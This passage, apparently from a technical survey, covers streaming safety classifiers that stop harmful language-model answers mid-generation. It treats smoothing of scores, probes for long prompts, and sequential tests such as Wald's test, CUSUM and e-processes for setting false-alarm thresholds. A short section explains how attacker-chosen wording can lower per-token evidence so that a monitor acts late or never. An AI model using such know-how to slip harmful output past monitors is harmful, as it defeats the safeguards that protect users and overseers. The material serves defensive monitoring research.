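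This gives a shared opening a graded score that reflects how such openings tend to end. How well the score estimates the p in the cost rule depends on which models write the continuations. The researchers avoid models that refuse too much, since refusals would hide the risk. An operator whose own model usually refuses should therefore expect StreamGuard's scores to overestimate the true risk. For example, if a guarded model would refuse 99 times in 100 after some opening, the true risk is about 1%, even if the four open models comply often enough to make the target 0.75.

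In their experiments, the choice of model to write the continuations affected both timing and false alarms. They measured timing on 813 unsafe answers in which annotators had marked the sentence where the harm begins, and counted a stop as on time if it came by the end of that sentence. With continuations from Llama alone, StreamGuard was on time for 93.8% of the answers and wrongly flagged 5.2% of a set of harmless answers that resemble unsafe ones. With Qwen2.5 alone, the figures were 85.9% and 4.4%. With the mixture of four models, they were 92.6% and 4.5%.

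The results also depend on how the 16 judgments are combined. Using the worst continuation instead of the average raised the on-time share to 95.1%, but it also raised the false positive rate from 4.5% to 6.8%, because it in effect tests whether harm is possible, which is true after most openings. Using the mildest continuation cut the on-time share to 82.5% and lowered the false positive rate only to 4.1%.

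On the same tests, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream in strict mode was on time for 89.9% of the answers and missed 7.9%, compared with 4.9% for StreamGuard. Its false positive rate was 4.6%, so StreamGuard's better timing did not come from flagging more harmless answers. However, small differences in false positive rate deserve little weight, because Qwen3Guard's reported rate is higher in loose mode than in strict mode. Loose mode treats more text as safe, so its rate would be expected to be lower.

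*FreoStream* (2026) identifies the same gap, that a streaming guard lacks the tokens still to come, and proposes what it calls future-aware reasoning to fill it. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, argue that no token labels or forecasts are necessary. A classifier that judges complete answers well, they reason, must already build up evidence of harm as it reads. They look for that evidence with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activations into many distinct features. For each feature j they compute

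s_j = (average in unsafe answers − average in safe answers) / (sum of the two standard deviations)

using the feature's highest value in each answer. They typically keep the 32 features with the largest s_j. The live score at each token is the sum of those features' values, each multiplied by its s_j.

NExT-Guard needs only whole-answer labels. Its F1 score, which combines precision and the share of harmful answers caught, averaged 84.3 out of 100 on three sets of answers, compared with 77.7 for the whole-answer Qwen3Guard it was built from. But the gain comes entirely from one set, SafeRLHF, where the score rose from 63.2 to 88.8. On the other two, NExT-Guard did slightly worse than the whole-answer Qwen3Guard. No other classifier in the comparison exceeded 64 on SafeRLHF, so the jump may reflect a better match to that set's definition of harm more than an ability to judge unfinished text.

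The same comparison raises doubts about how well the Streaming Content Monitor transfers to new data. Its 7-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 97.2 for harmful answers on its own test data, but averaged 74.5 on these three sets.

Classifiers that have to decide before the answer is finished still seem to lose some accuracy. *Predict, Don't React* reports an average F1 of 83.6 on six sets of answers for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard that reads the whole answer, compared with 80.4 for its streaming version and 81.9 for StreamGuard. The missing text may account for only part of this gap of two or three points, because the two versions of Qwen3Guard also differ in design. Holding back the answer until it is complete would therefore improve accuracy only slightly on these sets.

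### Smoothing the score

Even a well-trained classifier can give one harmless token a very high score, perhaps because it contains an alarming word. Since one score can end an answer, developers usually combine several neighbouring scores before comparing the result with the threshold. A sliding mean averages the latest M logits. An exponential moving average updates a single number at each token:

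s_t = α × z_t + (1 − α) × s_(t−1)

where z_t is the new logit, s_(t−1) is the previous average and α is the weight on the new logit. In live use, Cunningham and colleagues replace their probe's sliding mean with a moving average, so that the system stores one number per answer instead of the last 16 scores.

Suppose harmless tokens score −4, harmful tokens score +4, and the system acts when the smoothed logit exceeds +3. After a long harmless stretch the moving average is −4, and after k harmful tokens it is

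s = 4 − 8 × (1 − α)^k

The system therefore stops the answer once (1 − α)^k is below 1/8. With α = 0.5, three harmful tokens bring the average exactly to the threshold of +3, and the fourth pushes it above. But a single harmless token with a logit of +12 would also stop the answer, because it would raise the average from −4 to +4. A weight of 0.118 corresponds roughly to a 16-token window, using the common conversion 2/(16 + 1). With this weight, the same spike raises the average only to about −2.1 and the answer continues, but the system needs 17 harmful tokens before it stops an answer.

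The table applies other rules to the same scores.

| Rule | Harmful tokens needed | Single spike that would trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 1 | Above +3 |
| Two scores in a row above +3 | 2 | None |
| Moving average, weight 0.5 | 4 | Above +10 |
| Mean of the latest 10 tokens | 9 | Above +66 |
| Mean of the latest 16 tokens | 15 | Above +108 |
| Moving average, weight 0.118 | 17 | Above +55 |
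| Mean of the whole answer, after 100 harmless tokens | 701 | Above +703 |

The two-in-a-row rule looks best here only because the example is so regular. If each harmful token had an independent 50% chance of scoring above +3, the rule would take six tokens on average to trigger. False alarms also come in clusters, since one chemical name can cover several tokens. Four harmless tokens in a row at +4 would trigger both the two-in-a-row rule and the faster moving average, while the 16-token mean would reach only −2. The right amount of smoothing therefore depends on how long false alarms last, which an operator can measure on harmless traffic.

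If a set of instructions spreads its harm evenly over 400 tokens, waiting for 17 harmful tokens instead of 4 releases about 3% more of the harm. That small increase is worth accepting if the longer wait prevents many wrongful stops. But an insult would be over before the slower average triggered a block. At 50 tokens a second, a service could hold back all 17 tokens by delaying its output about a third of a second.

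Some of the delay in the example comes from using a threshold chosen for unsmoothed scores. With the threshold at 0, the slower average crosses it after only 6 harmful tokens, and the spike of +12 still doesn't push it over. An operator who adds smoothing should therefore choose a new threshold based on the smoothed scores.

*SentGuard* (2026) scores text only at the end of each sentence, so it avoids judging half-finished phrases. The classifier checks one sentence while the model writes the next, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. If sentences average 20 tokens, a 600-token answer gets 30 checks instead of 600, which leaves fewer chances for a false alarm. But the classifier can't act in the middle of a long sentence, and the user always has to wait for a sentence to finish and pass its check. *SentGuard* trains the classifier first on full conversations and then on prefixes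 that end at sentence boundaries, so that its training matches how it runs.

### When the text is very long

After smoothing, a system still has to combine many scores into one verdict, and the method matters most in long texts. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, using probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested prompts rather than answers, so their error rates don't transfer directly to a streaming classifier, but the same arithmetic applies.

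A mean probe averages its scores over the whole text. An attention probe also takes an average but learns which tokens should count for more. Other designs take a maximum. One computes a moving average with weight 0.5 and keeps its highest value. MultiMax has several scoring units, called heads, and adds up each head's single highest score. The design the researchers selected, the max of rolling means, takes an attention-weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and keeps the highest window:

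score = maximum over t of (sum of a_j × v_j) / (sum of a_j), for the 10 tokens ending at t

where v_j is a token's score and a_j its learned weight.

They trained most of the probes on short prompts and then tested them on prompts padded with code. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short harmless prompts flagged |
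|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Maximum of moving averages | 1.73% | 13.55% | 1.01% |
| MultiMax on an attention-trained probe | 0.0% | 43.97% | 1.88% |
| Max of rolling means with attention | 3.03% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 0.6% |

The mean fails because the harmless text outweighs the attack. If 100 harmful tokens have logits of +4 and 900,000 harmless ones have logits of −4, the mean is −3.999, which is too close to −4 for any usable threshold to separate the two. A maximum over windows still reflects the attack however much text surrounds it, but each extra window gives a harmless passage another chance to score high.

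Kramár and colleagues built the long harmless prompts from requests in their short test set, so the last two columns show the effect of length fairly directly. The false positive rate of the probe that uses the maximum of moving averages rose about thirteenfold. This is far less than the increase in length, as expected when neighbouring scores are similar, but the rise would still make the probe unusable on its own. The same probe also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

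The rolling-means probe avoided both failures without any long training examples. Training an attention probe on long prompts gave slightly better results on both measures but took about 22 times the resources. The researchers set all the thresholds on short prompts, so some of the false positives could come from a badly placed threshold rather than a bad design. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as natural-sounding stories.

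Most chat answers are much shorter than these prompts. In Sharma and colleagues' sample of 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges, answers averaged about 600 tokens and inputs about 19,300. A classifier that keeps the maximum score over the whole exchange therefore processes far more text that could trigger a false alarm than the answer alone. An operator can limit this by scoring the answer in the context of the prompt but taking the maximum only over the answer's tokens.

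### How early the systems act

The Streaming Content Monitor stopped harmful FineHarm answers 18% of the way through on average, or about 75 words in. It stopped over 80% of them within the first 30% of their tokens. But harmful words in FineHarm are spread roughly evenly from beginning to end, so the first few sentences often contained direct evidence of harm. The average stopping point therefore does not show that the monitor can predict harm before it appears.

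Fang and colleagues compared where classifiers stopped an answer with where the harm began. Annotators marked the first explicitly harmful token in 300 answers, chosen because their harmful passages were easy to locate. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor both tended to stop before that token, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to alarming keywords. NExT-Guard's stopping points followed the annotations closely.

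An early stop in an answer that does become harmful could equally be a good forecast. Distinguishing a forecast from a reaction to keywords requires harmless answers with similar openings, and the 300 answers include none. Qwen3Guard-Stream's 4.6% false positive rate on harmless answers that resemble unsafe ones gives the keyword explanation some support. StreamGuard's on-time measure has the same limitation, since it counts a stop at the first word of an unsafe answer as on time. In 91% of StreamGuard's test answers, the marked sentence is also the first one, so the test reveals little about harm that develops later.

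Sharma and colleagues' test on truncated answers measured what a reader would have received. Its 117 late stops were 1.17% of the 10,000 attack attempts, but the request classifier had already blocked some of those attempts.

The system blocked 9,670 attempts. If the output classifier had blocked all of them, 1.2% of its blocks would have come too late. If the request classifier had blocked 8,500, the output classifier would have blocked the other 1,170, and 10% of its blocks would have come too late. The second case is plausible because, in a separate test of the earlier prototype, the request classifier alone cut the share of successful attacks from about 14% to 2%. Adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

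An operator who repeats this test should divide the number of late stops by the number of answers the output classifier itself cut off, and record the detection delay for each one.

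## Deciding when the evidence is enough

A threshold that works for one look at an answer stops far too many harmless answers if the classifier applies it after every token. Suppose each look has a probability p of wrongly flagging a harmless answer, and the looks are independent. The probability of at least one false flag in n looks is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each look at a harmless answer has a 5% chance of raising a false flag, and the looks are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 40% after ten looks and 99% after 100. On the same assumption, an operator who checks a 600-token answer at every token and wants a false positive rate of 0.1% per answer can allow only about one false flag per 600,000 looks. Real scores aren't independent, so the operator can't work out the true rate per answer from the rate for a single look.

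Statisticians use the term "peeking" for testing repeatedly as data arrive without allowing for the number of tests. *CONSOL* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) points out this problem in an earlier method for deciding how many times to ask a language model the same question, which tested after each reply whether one answer was clearly ahead.

One remedy is to count false alarms per answer when setting the threshold. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) do this in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* for monitors that watch for a model getting stuck in a repetition loop. They use the lowest threshold at which no more than, say, 5% of healthy answers raise an alarm at any token, so the 5% already accounts for repeated checks. This works with any score, but it doesn't show how to combine the evidence from many tokens. Statisticians have developed tests that do this, with error rates that hold however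 often someone checks.

### Wald's test

These tests update the likelihood ratio (harmful against harmless) after every token. If x_1, x_2 and so on are the pieces of evidence from successive tokens, and each is independent of the others, the ratio after t tokens is a product:

Λ_t = [p_harmful(x_1) / p_harmless(x_1)] × … × [p_harmful(x_t) / p_harmless(x_t)]

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. With natural logarithms, evidence is measured in nats, and evidence that is twice as probable in harmful text as in harmless text adds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

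Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test in 1945, originally for quality control in factories. It compares Λ_t with two boundaries after each observation. For a classifier, the rule is to declare the answer harmful if Λ_t reaches A, declare it harmless if Λ_t falls to B, and otherwise read another token. If α is the false positive rate the operator wants and β the miss rate, Wald's approximate boundaries are

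A = (1 − β) / α

B = β / (1 − α)

A share 1 − β of harmful answers and a share α of harmless ones should end at the upper boundary. A harmful answer is therefore (1 − β)/α times as likely as a harmless one to stop there. This is the likelihood ratio at the boundary, which gives A. The same argument gives B.

Take a false positive rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 5%. The boundaries are A = 950 and B = 0.05, or +6.86 and −2.99 in nats. Suppose each harmful token adds 0.2 nats on average and each harmless token subtracts 0.2. (The 0.2 is an assumption, and an operator would have to measure it.) The average number of tokens needed for a harmful answer is

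[(1 − β) × ln A + β × ln B] / 0.2 = (0.95 × 6.86 − 0.05 × 2.99) / 0.2 ≈ 32

For a harmless answer, the same calculation gives about 15 tokens. If the evidence per token follows a normal distribution, a test that always reads a fixed number of tokens would need about 56 for the same error rates. The sequential test needs fewer because it stops early on clear cases and reads longer only on doubtful ones.

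Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test, whether the answer is harmful or harmless. The proof assumes independent observations from two known distributions. Because it concerns averages, a single answer can take many more than 32 tokens. The result is also about the number of tokens read, not the amount of harm released.

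Wald's boundaries are approximate because the ratio usually jumps past a boundary. Fischer and Ramdas (2025) point out in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that the approximate boundaries guarantee only that the two error rates add up to no more than α + β. In this example the possible excess is tiny, since the false positive rate can't exceed 0.105%. Boundaries of 1/α and β guarantee both rates but make decisions slightly later. Fischer and Ramdas reduce this delay by capping the ratio at 1/α, which lets them increase each token's contribution. Their version never stops later than the test with boundaries of 1/α and β, but it requires knowing how the evidence is distributed in harmless text.

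### Dropping the lower boundary

The lower boundary is a poor fit for a streaming classifier because the test would clear a typical harmless opening after about 15 tokens, and the pesticide answer turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs later. Clearing an answer early also gains little, since it only saves the compute for further checks, and a probe uses almost none.

The one-sided test therefore keeps only the upper boundary and acts when

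Λ_t ≥ 1/α

For a false positive rate of 0.1%, the boundary is 1,000. The guarantee covers the whole answer, regardless of its length or how often the classifier checks it.

The likelihood ratio can be read as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each token that the answer is harmful, at odds that would be fair if it were harmless. If the answer is harmless, the gambler's average wealth stays at 1, whatever rule the gambler uses for when to quit. If the gambler quits on reaching 1,000, at most one harmless answer in 1,000 can get that far, because otherwise average wealth would exceed 1. This result is called Ville's inequality.

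At 0.2 nats per harmful token, the one-sided test needs an average of ln 1,000 / 0.2, or about 35 tokens, to act on text that is harmful from the start. (This and the delays below ignore overshoot, which adds a token or two.) Making the false-alarm limit ten times stricter adds ln 10 / 0.2, or about 11.5 tokens. Halving the evidence per token adds more, because it doubles the whole delay. A classifier that extracted 0.3 nats per token could meet a limit of 0.01% in about 31 tokens, sooner than the original classifier meets 0.1%.

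The operator no longer chooses a miss rate. The test would eventually catch any harmful text that continued forever, so it misses only harmful text that ends too soon. If the evidence is normally distributed, the test would miss about a third of answers that consist of 40 harmful tokens, but only about 1% of those that consist of 100.

If 1 answer in 100,000 is harmful, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises the probability of harm only to about 1%. An operator who thinks missing a harmful answer is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one should block when that probability reaches 0.1%. This happens at a likelihood ratio of about 100, and blocking there gives a false positive rate of up to 1%.

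### Harm that starts partway through

The one-sided test is slow to detect harm that starts late in an answer. After 100 harmless tokens, the log of the ratio has fallen to about −20. If the text then turns harmful, the log has to rise 20 nats to get back to zero and another 6.9 to reach the boundary, which takes 135 tokens. This happens because the long harmless opening counts as evidence that the whole answer is harmless, even though it reveals little about what comes next.

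E. S. Page published a fix in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. It adds up the same evidence but never lets the total fall below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + ln[p_harmful(x_t) / p_harmless(x_t)])

The system acts when S_t reaches a boundary h. During harmless text the sum keeps returning to zero, so if harm starts at token 100, there is almost no earlier evidence of harmlessness to overcome. In effect, the CUSUM starts a new one-sided test at every token and acts as soon as any of these tests reaches the boundary.

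Designers usually set h by choosing the average number of harmless tokens between false alarms, which is at least e^h. To allow one false alarm per 10 million tokens, h must be ln 10,000,000, or about 16.1. At 0.2 nats per token, the average delay after the harm begins is about 81 tokens. If answers average 600 tokens, the system wrongly stops at most about 0.006% of harmless ones, or up to about 600 a day on the service with 10 million daily exchanges.

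An operator who wants the same 0.1% false-alarm rate per answer as before can use a lower boundary. Harm could begin at any of the 600 tokens in a 600-token answer, so the operator divides the 0.1% equally among 600 tests, one for each starting point. The boundary is then ln 600,000, or 13.3, and the average delay is 67 tokens.

| Rule | Boundary in nats | Harmless 600-token answers stopped, at most | Delay if harm starts immediately | Delay if harm starts after 100 harmless tokens |
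|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald's test | +6.86 and −2.99 | About 0.1% | 32 tokens | Usually never acts, having cleared the answer |
| One-sided test | +6.91 | 0.1% | 35 tokens | 135 tokens |
| CUSUM, 0.1% per answer | +13.3 | 0.1% | 67 tokens | 67 tokens |
| CUSUM, one false alarm per 10 million tokens | +16.1 | 0.006% | 81 tokens | 81 tokens |

Not knowing where the harm starts therefore adds about 32 tokens to the wait, raising it from 35 to 67. The added wait grows slowly with the length of the answer, and would be only six tokens longer for a 2,000-token answer than for a 600-token one.

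If a set of instructions spreads its harm evenly over 400 tokens, about a fifth of the harm gets through during a delay of 81 tokens. Holding back 81 tokens would prevent most of that, but would add a wait of 1.6 seconds at 50 tokens a second. At this rate of evidence, both CUSUMs would be too slow to stop an insult or a private phone number.

Gary Lorden proved that no rule can do much better under these assumptions. If γ is the average number of tokens between false alarms and D the average evidence per harmful token, the delay can't fall below about

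ln γ / D

when γ is large. Lorden measured delay from the least favourable starting point for the harm, and the CUSUM comes close to this limit. A faster classifier at the same false-alarm rate therefore needs more evidence per token.

### What real scores do to the calculation

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, compared this limit with working detectors. The detectors had to notice when a model begins to make things up rather than when it begins to do harm, but the problem has the same structure. The test data contained 2,700 answers, 943 of them with at least one invented passage, and the detectors read 33 measurements per token. Itkin estimated that those measurements carried about 3.5 nats per token. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the theoretical limit was a delay of 1.3 tokens.

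| Detector | Average delay when it caught the onset | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, each token on its own | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear classifier, each token on its own | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network with a CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The best delay was about nine times the theoretical minimum, and the detector that achieved it missed three quarters of the cases. The invented passages averaged only about 11 tokens, so many probably ended before enough evidence had built up. The false-alarm limit was also very loose. Answers averaged about 120 tokens, so the limit allowed roughly one false alarm per clean answer, which is too many for a chat service.

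In Itkin's breakdown of the improvement, moving from a linear to a nonlinear score saved 12.9 tokens, and adding up the evidence with a CUSUM saved 4.5. A recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier tokens, saved another 1.9, too little to distinguish from chance.

Most of the remaining gap comes from scores that aren't true likelihood ratios. Itkin calculated that the recurrent network's score provided only 0.78 of the estimated 3.5 nats per token. Recalibrating the scores by a constant factor can't recover the difference, because the boundary moves by the same factor. Reshaping the scores to match the observed frequencies recovered only 12% more. A CUSUM that instead modeled the 33 measurements with normal distributions took about 41 tokens, longer than the linear classifier, because those distributions fit the data poorly.

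Correlation between tokens causes a different error. If a chemical name covers four tokens and each one contributes the full evidence for the name, the classifier counts the same evidence four times. If this happens throughout an answer, the total reaches 6.9 nats when the true evidence is only 1.7 nats, a likelihood ratio of 5.6. The one-sided test's guaranteed maximum false-alarm probability then rises from 0.1% to about 18%. For the CUSUM with a boundary of 16.1, the guaranteed average distance between false alarms falls from 10 million tokens to 56.

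The likelihood ratio is still valid when tokens are correlated, as long as the probability of each token's evidence is calculated given everything before it. The second token of a chemical name then adds almost nothing. Ville's inequality still holds for a ratio calculated this way, but the simple formulas for delay no longer hold and are difficult to correct. The observed delay was 11.5 tokens, while Itkin's formula for independent tokens predicted 5.9 and the standard correction for correlation predicted about 126. Operators will therefore have to measure the delay on real answers.

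In a CUSUM, harmless text must also lower the sum on average. Itkin ensures this by subtracting the midpoint between the average scores of accurate and invented tokens. If a developer subtracts the harmless average instead, harmless text no longer lowers the sum on average, and chance variation pushes it upward. If the evidence is normally distributed and as variable as in the worked example, a boundary of 16.1 would then produce a false alarm about every 700 tokens.

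Finally, an answer may turn from harmless to harmful gradually. De Negri and colleagues found that on two of three models, probes typically raised their first alarm 137 to 232 tokens before the model began repeating itself. On the third, the first alarm typically came after the repetition began. If harmful answers also give advance signs, a CUSUM could act before any harm appears, but the 81-token calculation would no longer apply. Repetition loops are a fault in generation, so they may give more warning than harmful content does.

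### When the score already covers the whole prefix

Many streaming classifiers score everything written so far. Adding up such scores would count the opening words again at every token, but there may be no need to add anything. If p_t is a calibrated probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and b is the share of harmful answers in the data used for calibration, then

Λ_t = [p_t / (1 − p_t)] × [(1 − b) / b]

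The one-sided test then becomes a constant threshold on the score. If half the calibration answers are harmful, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 corresponds to a score of 0.999. If HaloGuard 2.0 were perfectly calibrated on such data, its single-score threshold, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 39, would stop at most 1 in 39 harmless answers, or 2.6%.

This version also works when harm appears late in an answer, provided that the harmful answers in the calibration data turn harmful at many different points. Harmless openings are then common in both classes, so reading one lowers the ratio only slightly.

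Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, use the same mathematics to steer a model away from unsafe text. Their system lets the model write a token only if the probability that the answer will end up safe stays above a cut-off c. Let q be the probability, before the model writes anything, that its answer to a given prompt will be safe. Among answers to that prompt that would have been safe anyway, the share in which the system intervenes is at most

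[c / (1 − c)] × [(1 − q) / q]

With a cut-off of 10%, the limit is about 0.11% for a prompt with a 99% chance of a safe answer and 11% for a prompt with a 50% chance. The guarantee therefore protects users much less when their innocent questions resemble dangerous ones.

The bound requires the true probability at every prefix, which nobody has. Einbinder and colleagues acknowledge that a learned estimate may violate the bound, and they reset the cut-off using a separate set of safe answers.

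### Text written to avoid the classifier

An attacker can influence how a harmful answer is worded, and so how much evidence each token provides. Lorden's limit doesn't account for the worst-case wording, although it does allow for the worst place at which harm could start. If the wording reduces the evidence from 0.2 to 0.05 nats per token, the CUSUM's average delay rises from 81 to 322 tokens, which is most of a 400-token set of instructions. If the text looks more like harmless answers than harmful ones, the sum keeps returning to zero and the system may never act.

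The false-alarm guarantee still holds when attackers change their methods, because it depends only on harmless answers, which attackers don't control. An operator can therefore promise ordinary users a low false-alarm rate without knowing anything about future attacks. The operator can't make a similar promise about missed attacks, because a catch rate measured on last month's attacks may not apply to next month's.

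### What anytime-valid tests repair

An anytime-valid test keeps its false-alarm guarantee no matter when the operator stops. Most such tests use an e-process, a running score that generalises the gambler's wealth and never goes below zero. If the text is harmless, the score averages at most 1 under any stopping rule, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

The likelihood ratio is one e-process, but others need less information. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, build one from yes-or-no flags and use it to stop AI agents that are failing at a task. At each step they multiply the total by

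exp(λ × X) / (1 − p_0 + p_0 × exp(λ))

where X is 1 if a monitor flags the step and 0 if not, p_0 is the highest flag rate expected in runs that don't need stopping, and λ sets the size of the bet. With p_0 = 10% and exp(λ) = 5, a flag multiplies the total by 3.57 and an unflagged step by 0.71. Three flags in a row take it from 1 to about 46, which is past the boundary of 20 for a 5% false-alarm limit.

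On a set of software-repair tasks, the method saved 34% of the tokens and stopped 13.64% of the runs that would have succeeded. The second figure is consistent with stopping 3 of 22 such runs, a sample so small that the true rate could easily be half or double what was reported.

E-processes solve the problem of repeated looks without requiring a known answer length or independent tokens. But the operator still has to know how the evidence behaves in harmless text, and usually has only an estimate. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) converts the scores from any existing checker into an estimated likelihood ratio by training a small classifier for each step. It uses the boundary 1/α only if the ratio is exact. For an estimated ratio, it sets the boundary from the highest values the ratio reaches in successful runs, which again requires calibration data.

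An e-process can't add information that the scores lack. If the classifier gives the same score to a dangerous procedure and a textbook overview, the running total of evidence won't grow on either. An e-process also doesn't fix the one-sided test's slowness to detect harm that appears late in the output.

### Sequential tests on AI output

No AI provider appears to have publicly reported using Wald's test, a CUSUM or an e-process to stop live answers. The published streaming systems use simpler rules, such as acting on two high scores in a row. Providers may use sequential tests without saying so.

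Researchers have applied these methods to related problems. Lee and colleagues use Wald's test to decide when a model has given the same reply often enough to stop asking, which cut token use by 64% to 89% compared with always asking 40 times. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies a CUSUM to users' prompts to detect a sustained rise in how unpredictable the text is. *SafeDream* (2026) applies one to risk scores from successive turns of a conversation. It subtracts the average score of benign conversations, so false alarms could become more frequent in longer conversations.

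*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test on harmful output. It compares two versions of E-valuator with a single threshold calibrated on held-out data, using the same scores for every method. The Streaming Content Monitor scored the first dataset, FineHarm, token by token. The second dataset was a collection of conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful replies, and Llama Guard scored each conversation after every turn.

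All the methods kept false alarms within the chosen limit on both datasets. The single threshold caught the largest share of harmful answers on FineHarm, while the version of E-valuator with a calibrated boundary caught the largest share of harmful conversations. The single threshold raised alarms earlier on both datasets. The choice of scores mattered more than the rule, since the methods caught nearly all the harmful answers on FineHarm but fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations.

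Schirmer and colleagues also tested the methods on solutions to maths problems. For one of the two models, the version of E-valuator with the fixed 1/α boundary exceeded its limit at both 5% and 10%, which can happen when the ratio is estimated. Their results on speed conflict with those of Sadhuka and colleagues, who had reported that E-valuator ended failing runs earlier than simple thresholds did. Schirmer and colleagues average the delay only over the cases each method catches, which can make a method look slow if it catches harder cases. This can't fully explain the result on FineHarm, where the single threshold caught more cases and was still faster.

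This is likely because these scores already take the earlier text into account, so accumulating them again mostly adds estimation error. A CUSUM helps more when each score covers only a token or a short chunk, as with a simple probe or a filter that checks 50 characters at a time. In either case, the operator should start with the theoretical boundary and adjust it until the share of real harmless answers that the system stops matches the false-alarm budget.

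## Setting the threshold on data and keeping it valid

Matching a threshold to a false-alarm budget takes a sample of harmless traffic and six steps:

1. Choose the unit for counting false alarms, such as an answer, a task or an account.
2. Fix the budget, which is the largest share of harmless units that the system may act on.
3. Collect harmless units that resemble live traffic, and let each one run to its end.
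4. Record the highest score in each unit, after any smoothing.
5. Set the threshold so that few enough of these highest scores lie above it.
6. Count the false alarms on fresh units that played no part in the choice.

The operator should measure the false positive rate per unit the system acts on. If a flag ends one answer, the operator can use the rate per answer, but if it suspends an account, the operator needs the rate per account. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), an audit of monitors for AI agents, shows that if a unit has n chances for a false alarm, each with probability p, the rate per unit can be anything from p to n × p. Suppose each account receives 500 answers a month and the false positive rate is 0.05% per answer. If false alarms occur independently, 22% of innocent accounts get at least one each month. If they always affect the same few users, the share of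 accounts is much smaller, but those users have many answers blocked.

Harmless traffic is fairly easy to collect because nearly all traffic is harmless. If 1 answer in 100,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 live answers will usually contain no harmful ones, so nobody has to label them all. But people should read the few answers with the highest scores, because the threshold depends on them and a real attack left among them would push it too high. The sample should include only one answer per account, since one person's answers often resemble one another and the calculations below assume independent units.

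From the logs of a classifier that already stops answers, an operator can count how many more answers a lower threshold would stop, but not how many fewer a higher one would stop, because the score might have kept rising if the answer had continued. To measure the effect of a higher threshold, the operator has to run the classifier without letting it stop answers, at least on part of the traffic.

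### How much harmless traffic is enough

Suppose an operator scores 59 harmless answers and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. The true false positive rate can exceed 5% only if all 59 answers happened to come from the lower-scoring 95% of harmless traffic. The probability of that is 0.95^59, or 4.8%, so the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5%. In general, certifying a rate α with 95% confidence takes at least

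m = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

independent harmless units, or about 3/α when α is small.

| False-alarm budget | Harmless units needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |
| 1 in 105,000 | About 315,000 |

At the last budget, half of all stops would be correct in the earlier example with 10 million exchanges a day.

These are minimum sample sizes, and they force the operator to put the threshold at the highest harmless score in the sample, where the classifier may catch little. A larger sample allows a lower threshold for the same budget. Schirmer and colleagues describe two ways to choose it. One computes an upper confidence limit on the false positive rate at each possible threshold and takes the most sensitive threshold whose limit is within the budget. The other, conformal risk control, takes the most sensitive threshold for which

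(false alarms in the sample + 1) / (sample size + 1) ≤ budget

This keeps the rate within the budget on average over the samples the operator might have drawn, but not necessarily for the one it drew. The table applies both rules to a budget of 0.1%, using the exact confidence limit in Gao's audit for the first rule.

| Harmless answers | Threshold with 95% confidence | Threshold that meets the budget on average | Chance that the average rule exceeds the budget |
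|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | Not possible | Highest score | 37% |
| 2,995 | Highest score | 2nd highest | 20% |
| 10,000 | 5th highest | 10th highest | 46% |
| 100,000 | 84th highest | 100th highest | 49% |

With 100,000 answers, the choice between the average rule and the confidence limit hardly matters, because even the average rule will rarely produce a rate above 0.12%. With a few thousand answers, the confidence limit protects users better but catches less harm. Schirmer and colleagues found the same trade-off when they monitored solutions to maths problems, where the average rule caught more of the wrong ones.

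The confirmation sample has to be larger than you would guess from the budget alone. Suppose the true false-alarm rate is 0.05% and the budget is 0.1%. A fresh sample of 10,000 answers will contain five false alarms on average, but the operator can certify that the threshold meets the budget only if there are four or fewer. The threshold would therefore fail the check more than half the time, even though it meets the budget. With 50,000 fresh answers, it would pass more than 99% of the time. If the threshold fails and the operator chooses another, the next check needs new data.

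Schirmer and colleagues also apply the method in reverse to limit misses. Given a set of harmful examples, they choose the least sensitive threshold that keeps the miss rate within a limit. They know of no other monitoring tool for language models that guarantees such a limit. It worked on the maths problems, although strict limits on misses came with high false alarm rates. An operator can limit either error rate this way, but a single threshold can satisfy limits on both only if the scores separate the two classes well enough. The guarantee on misses doesn't cover new kinds of attack.

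Calibration does not improve a poor score. Schirmer and colleagues compared a trained checker of maths solutions with a signal that needs no separate checker, the model's own confidence in its least certain token. Both signals can be given a valid false-alarm guarantee, but at a false-alarm limit of about 30%, monitors using the trained checker caught over 90% of wrong solutions, while those using the model's confidence caught around half.

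### Anthropic's limits on refusals

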